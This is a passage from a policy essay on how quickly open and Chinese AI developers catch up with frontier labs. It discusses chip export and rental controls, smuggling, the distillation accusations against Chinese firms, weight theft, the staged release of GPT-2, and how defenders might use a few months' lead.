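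AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

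Other evidence suggests that the usual estimates of how far open models trail the leading ones are too low. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. A developer can train its model to do well on public tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. Comparing release dates also leaves out the months in which a leader uses a model internally before selling it.

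### Restricting chips

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

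#### Rented chips and customer checks

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

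Suppose each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. A company that rented 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a little over seven months to match the computation behind Kimi K2.5. The limit prevents a frontier-sized run at one site, but a patient and efficient follower could still train a useful model. Splitting the work between data centres that share computing resources doesn't get around the limit, because the rule adds them together.

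Enforcement of the US rule on remote access to advanced computing depends on customer checks. Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, even indirectly, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. It applies too when someone else trains a model and supplies it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

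These checks cover who owns the customer but not whether it tests its models, so a reckless American start-up can rent as many chips as it can afford while a careful Chinese laboratory cannot. A check designed for safety would cover the size of a planned training run and the precautions around it, and would apply equally to domestic customers.

The rule is also legally limited to controlling chips, so it affects rental only through what the chips' owners do with them. The House has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department license remote access itself, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

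#### The three bills before Congress

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three more chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so all three are likely to become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Main limitation |
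|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips | Reports disagree on whether the ban is permanent or lasts at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to countries such as China | The Commerce Department may have up to a year to impose it |
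| Match Act | Limit sales of chipmaking machines by allied countries' companies | US officials must negotiate with allies first, and companies may still service existing machines with permission |

Lau and colleagues describe the Overwatch ban as permanent, while Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months. The difference matters because, if efficiency triples each year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of five in 18 months.

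The Chip Security Act may be easier to evade than it sounds. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill would accept "periodic" inspections as one of several security methods. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back for the day. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but inspectors in other fields use surprise visits to prevent this kind of evasion. Software that reports a chip's location would be harder to fool, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use it.

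Anthropic and OpenAI support the three bills, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that by mid-November the Trump administration had commented on the bills but had not endorsed them.

#### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese developers

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all of those were H100s in one place, a developer could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so few buyers could complete a run that large.

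Officials have acted against some suspected smuggling channels. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven companies in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of supplying restricted chips to China. But the department itself had approved 880,000 chips by May, more than six times the central estimate of a year's smuggling, so its licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling does.

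The rental restrictions may already be having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware adds that China's lag could grow to nine months if distillation also becomes harder. But the restrictions were only weeks old, and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

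Chinese developers' progress gives reason to doubt that a shortage of chips can hold newcomers back for long. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Making up that difference through better algorithms alone would leave Chinese developers two and a half years behind if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or one year behind if they became 16 times as efficient. They are actually about six months behind. This is partly because American companies divide their chips among many models and use many of those chips to serve customers, but Chinese developers have probably also gained from rented chips, published research and copying.

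Chip controls also delay followers less when algorithms improve faster. For example, a follower might be able to afford only a tenth of the computation it needs. Without controls, its computing power doubles every year, and with fully effective controls, it stays the same.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to catch up without controls | Time with controls | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 10 months |
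| 6 times | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 4 months |
| 16 times | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 2 months |

If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, chip controls could lose much of their value just when the leading developers want more time. The controls would still limit how many copies of a model a follower could run, which matters for dangers that depend on scale, such as an attack by thousands of agents.

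### Copying a rival's model

A company that distils a rival's model sends it many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. If the rival shows its model's reasoning step by step, the copier can train on that too. Distillation costs far less than discovering independently how to produce the same behaviour.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

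| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to phrase politically sensitive answers |

Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

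Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation. DeepSeek faced a similar accusation over OpenAI's models in 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained its V3 base model on their outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers those models had written. That is plausible, since such text is common online, but it does not address Anthropic's claim about fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot check that claim either, because Anthropic holds the account records.

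The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the companies gained. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation clearly does not replace pretraining, but a small number of very good examples can still improve a model a great deal in later training. The case that copying Claude made a large difference to DeepSeek is weak, because DeepSeek accounted for under 1 per cent of the exchanges.

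#### The joint response

The Hindustan Times reported that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about distillation, but were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share.

Sharing information makes sense because a copier blocked by one company can turn to another. If each of the three companies has a 50% chance of recognising a network of fraudulent accounts and they work separately, all three will block it only one time in eight. If any company that recognises it alerts the others, all three will block it seven times in eight.

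Companies can also give copiers less to learn from. Several now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences. Hiding the reasoning has a safety drawback, because customers and outside researchers can no longer check it for signs that a model is doing something it should not.

#### Safety or market position

The companies argue that copying is a safety risk because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Some evidence supports this. Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused of copying, helped AISI and CAISI develop attacks on software without refusing, according to The Decoder. But Moonshot could have added safeguards whether or not it had copied anyone. The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does worse on the hardest attacks. If so, copying transfers everyday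 skills more easily than the most dangerous ones, and blocking it protects the leading companies' sales more than it improves safety.

Leading developers have a strong commercial reason to slow down followers that charge far less. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times the estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well five months later.

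The leading developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, however careful those customers are. This protects the leaders' market position. If safety were their only aim, they could license distillation to developers that accept independent testing and keep the safeguards. Their joint detection of distillation probably delays some careless developers, so it serves safety as well as market position, but it doesn't distinguish careless competitors from careful ones.

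#### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, which distillation cannot match. If a leader has a six-month lead and a 5 per cent chance each month of having its weights stolen, there is about a one-in-four chance that theft will end the lead early. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts go further and argue that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

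Protecting model weights from theft depends mainly on the companies, although the US government briefly planned to restrict exports of some weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule on rented chips formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

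Better security deserves priority over most of the other restrictions. It keeps a dangerous model from criminals and hostile states as well as competitors, and it does not stop an honest newcomer from building its own model.

### Publishing weights and methods

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no export control or security measure keeps the model from newcomers. Since 2019, when OpenAI first held back a language model, people have debated whether developers should publish weights.

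#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It therefore published a research paper and only the smallest version, which had less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

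Before then, in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own version of the full-sized model. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that since almost anyone could repeat their work, releasing the model would let researchers prepare for its misuse.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to replicate GPT-2 and planned to publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution that might matter more for later models. His decision shows that a norm can influence a newcomer who has no legal duty or commercial tie to the leader. But withholding his model made no practical difference, because Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs, which was enough to make a replica publicly available.

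OpenAI used the delay to study, with outside researchers, how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics took this as proof that the fear had been exaggerated, but the finding is weak evidence about today's models, which can do far more damage. A frontier model also costs far too much for two graduates like Gokaslan and Cohen to reproduce, though well-funded followers still take about as long as they did.

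#### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that publishing research and code would usually be good in the short term because it spreads useful technology. He worried that in the last stage before very powerful AI, shared methods could produce the kind of close race whose dangers he had helped model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

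Bostrom still favoured openness about safety methods, plans and goals, even where a developer keeps its capabilities secret. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep AI's benefits for itself, and outsiders can help with safety only if they know what a project is doing. The leading companies only partly follow this advice, since they publish many safety tests but say little about how close their unreleased systems are to a dangerous threshold.

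#### Open weights today

The case for open weights is stronger than it was in 2019 because many more people now depend on AI. According to AISI, users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, also requires direct access to the weights.

The main risk is that a developer cannot recall published weights or control how people use them, which also complicates licensing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that openly releasing very capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious groups. They also doubt that defenders could keep up, because a biological weapon seems much easier to make than to defend against.

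As with a licence, a norm against releasing weights would have much smaller drawbacks if it covered only the few models with specific dangerous abilities. Developers would first test a model with its safeguards removed. If it gave substantial help with, say, biological weapons, they would withhold the weights but could still give vetted researchers access.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of a fairly small model. This hardly affected its general abilities, and the model still lacked the knowledge after the researchers trained it on 300 million tokens of such material. However, it could use dangerous information that a user supplied in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than cybersecurity, where attack and defence require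 largely the same skills.

Such norms work only if nearly every developer near the frontier follows them. Gokaslan and Cohen needed no permission from OpenAI to replicate GPT-2, and an American agreement on open weights would not bind Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek. But these companies may have their own reasons to accept a narrow rule, since an engineered virus would threaten Chinese cities as much as American ones. Chip controls make such an agreement harder to negotiate if they convince Chinese developers that the real aim is to keep them behind.

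### What a few months could be used for

A lead of four to seven months gives cybersecurity defenders what AISI calls preparation time. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model of the same ability. Many companies can install a software update within days, so a few months could protect them from much of the danger. Hospitals and factories would need longer because they often run equipment that is hard to update.

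The same six-month delay would be enough to extend safety checks at companies that sell made-to-order DNA, but not to develop and distribute vaccines against an unknown virus. Even with enormous funding, the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first authorisation. A model that substantially helps to make a new virus would therefore have to be kept out of careless hands for years. Chip controls and anti-copying measures alone are unlikely to achieve that, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly.

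Governments could use the months to make rules, but they work slowly. The White House task force's review alone lasts 120 days, as long as the open-weight lag Epoch estimates.

Alignment research would benefit from extra time only if the leading developers slowed down. Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade American politicians to allow a slowdown. She argues that their fear of China is largely psychological and persists despite repeated evidence that Chinese models are months behind.

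Defenders can use the time even if the leaders keep racing, because the deadline for preparing against a particular model depends on when followers catch up with it. But if a leader spends those six months building a more capable model, defenders will have another set of attacks to prepare for before they have finished preparing for the last set.
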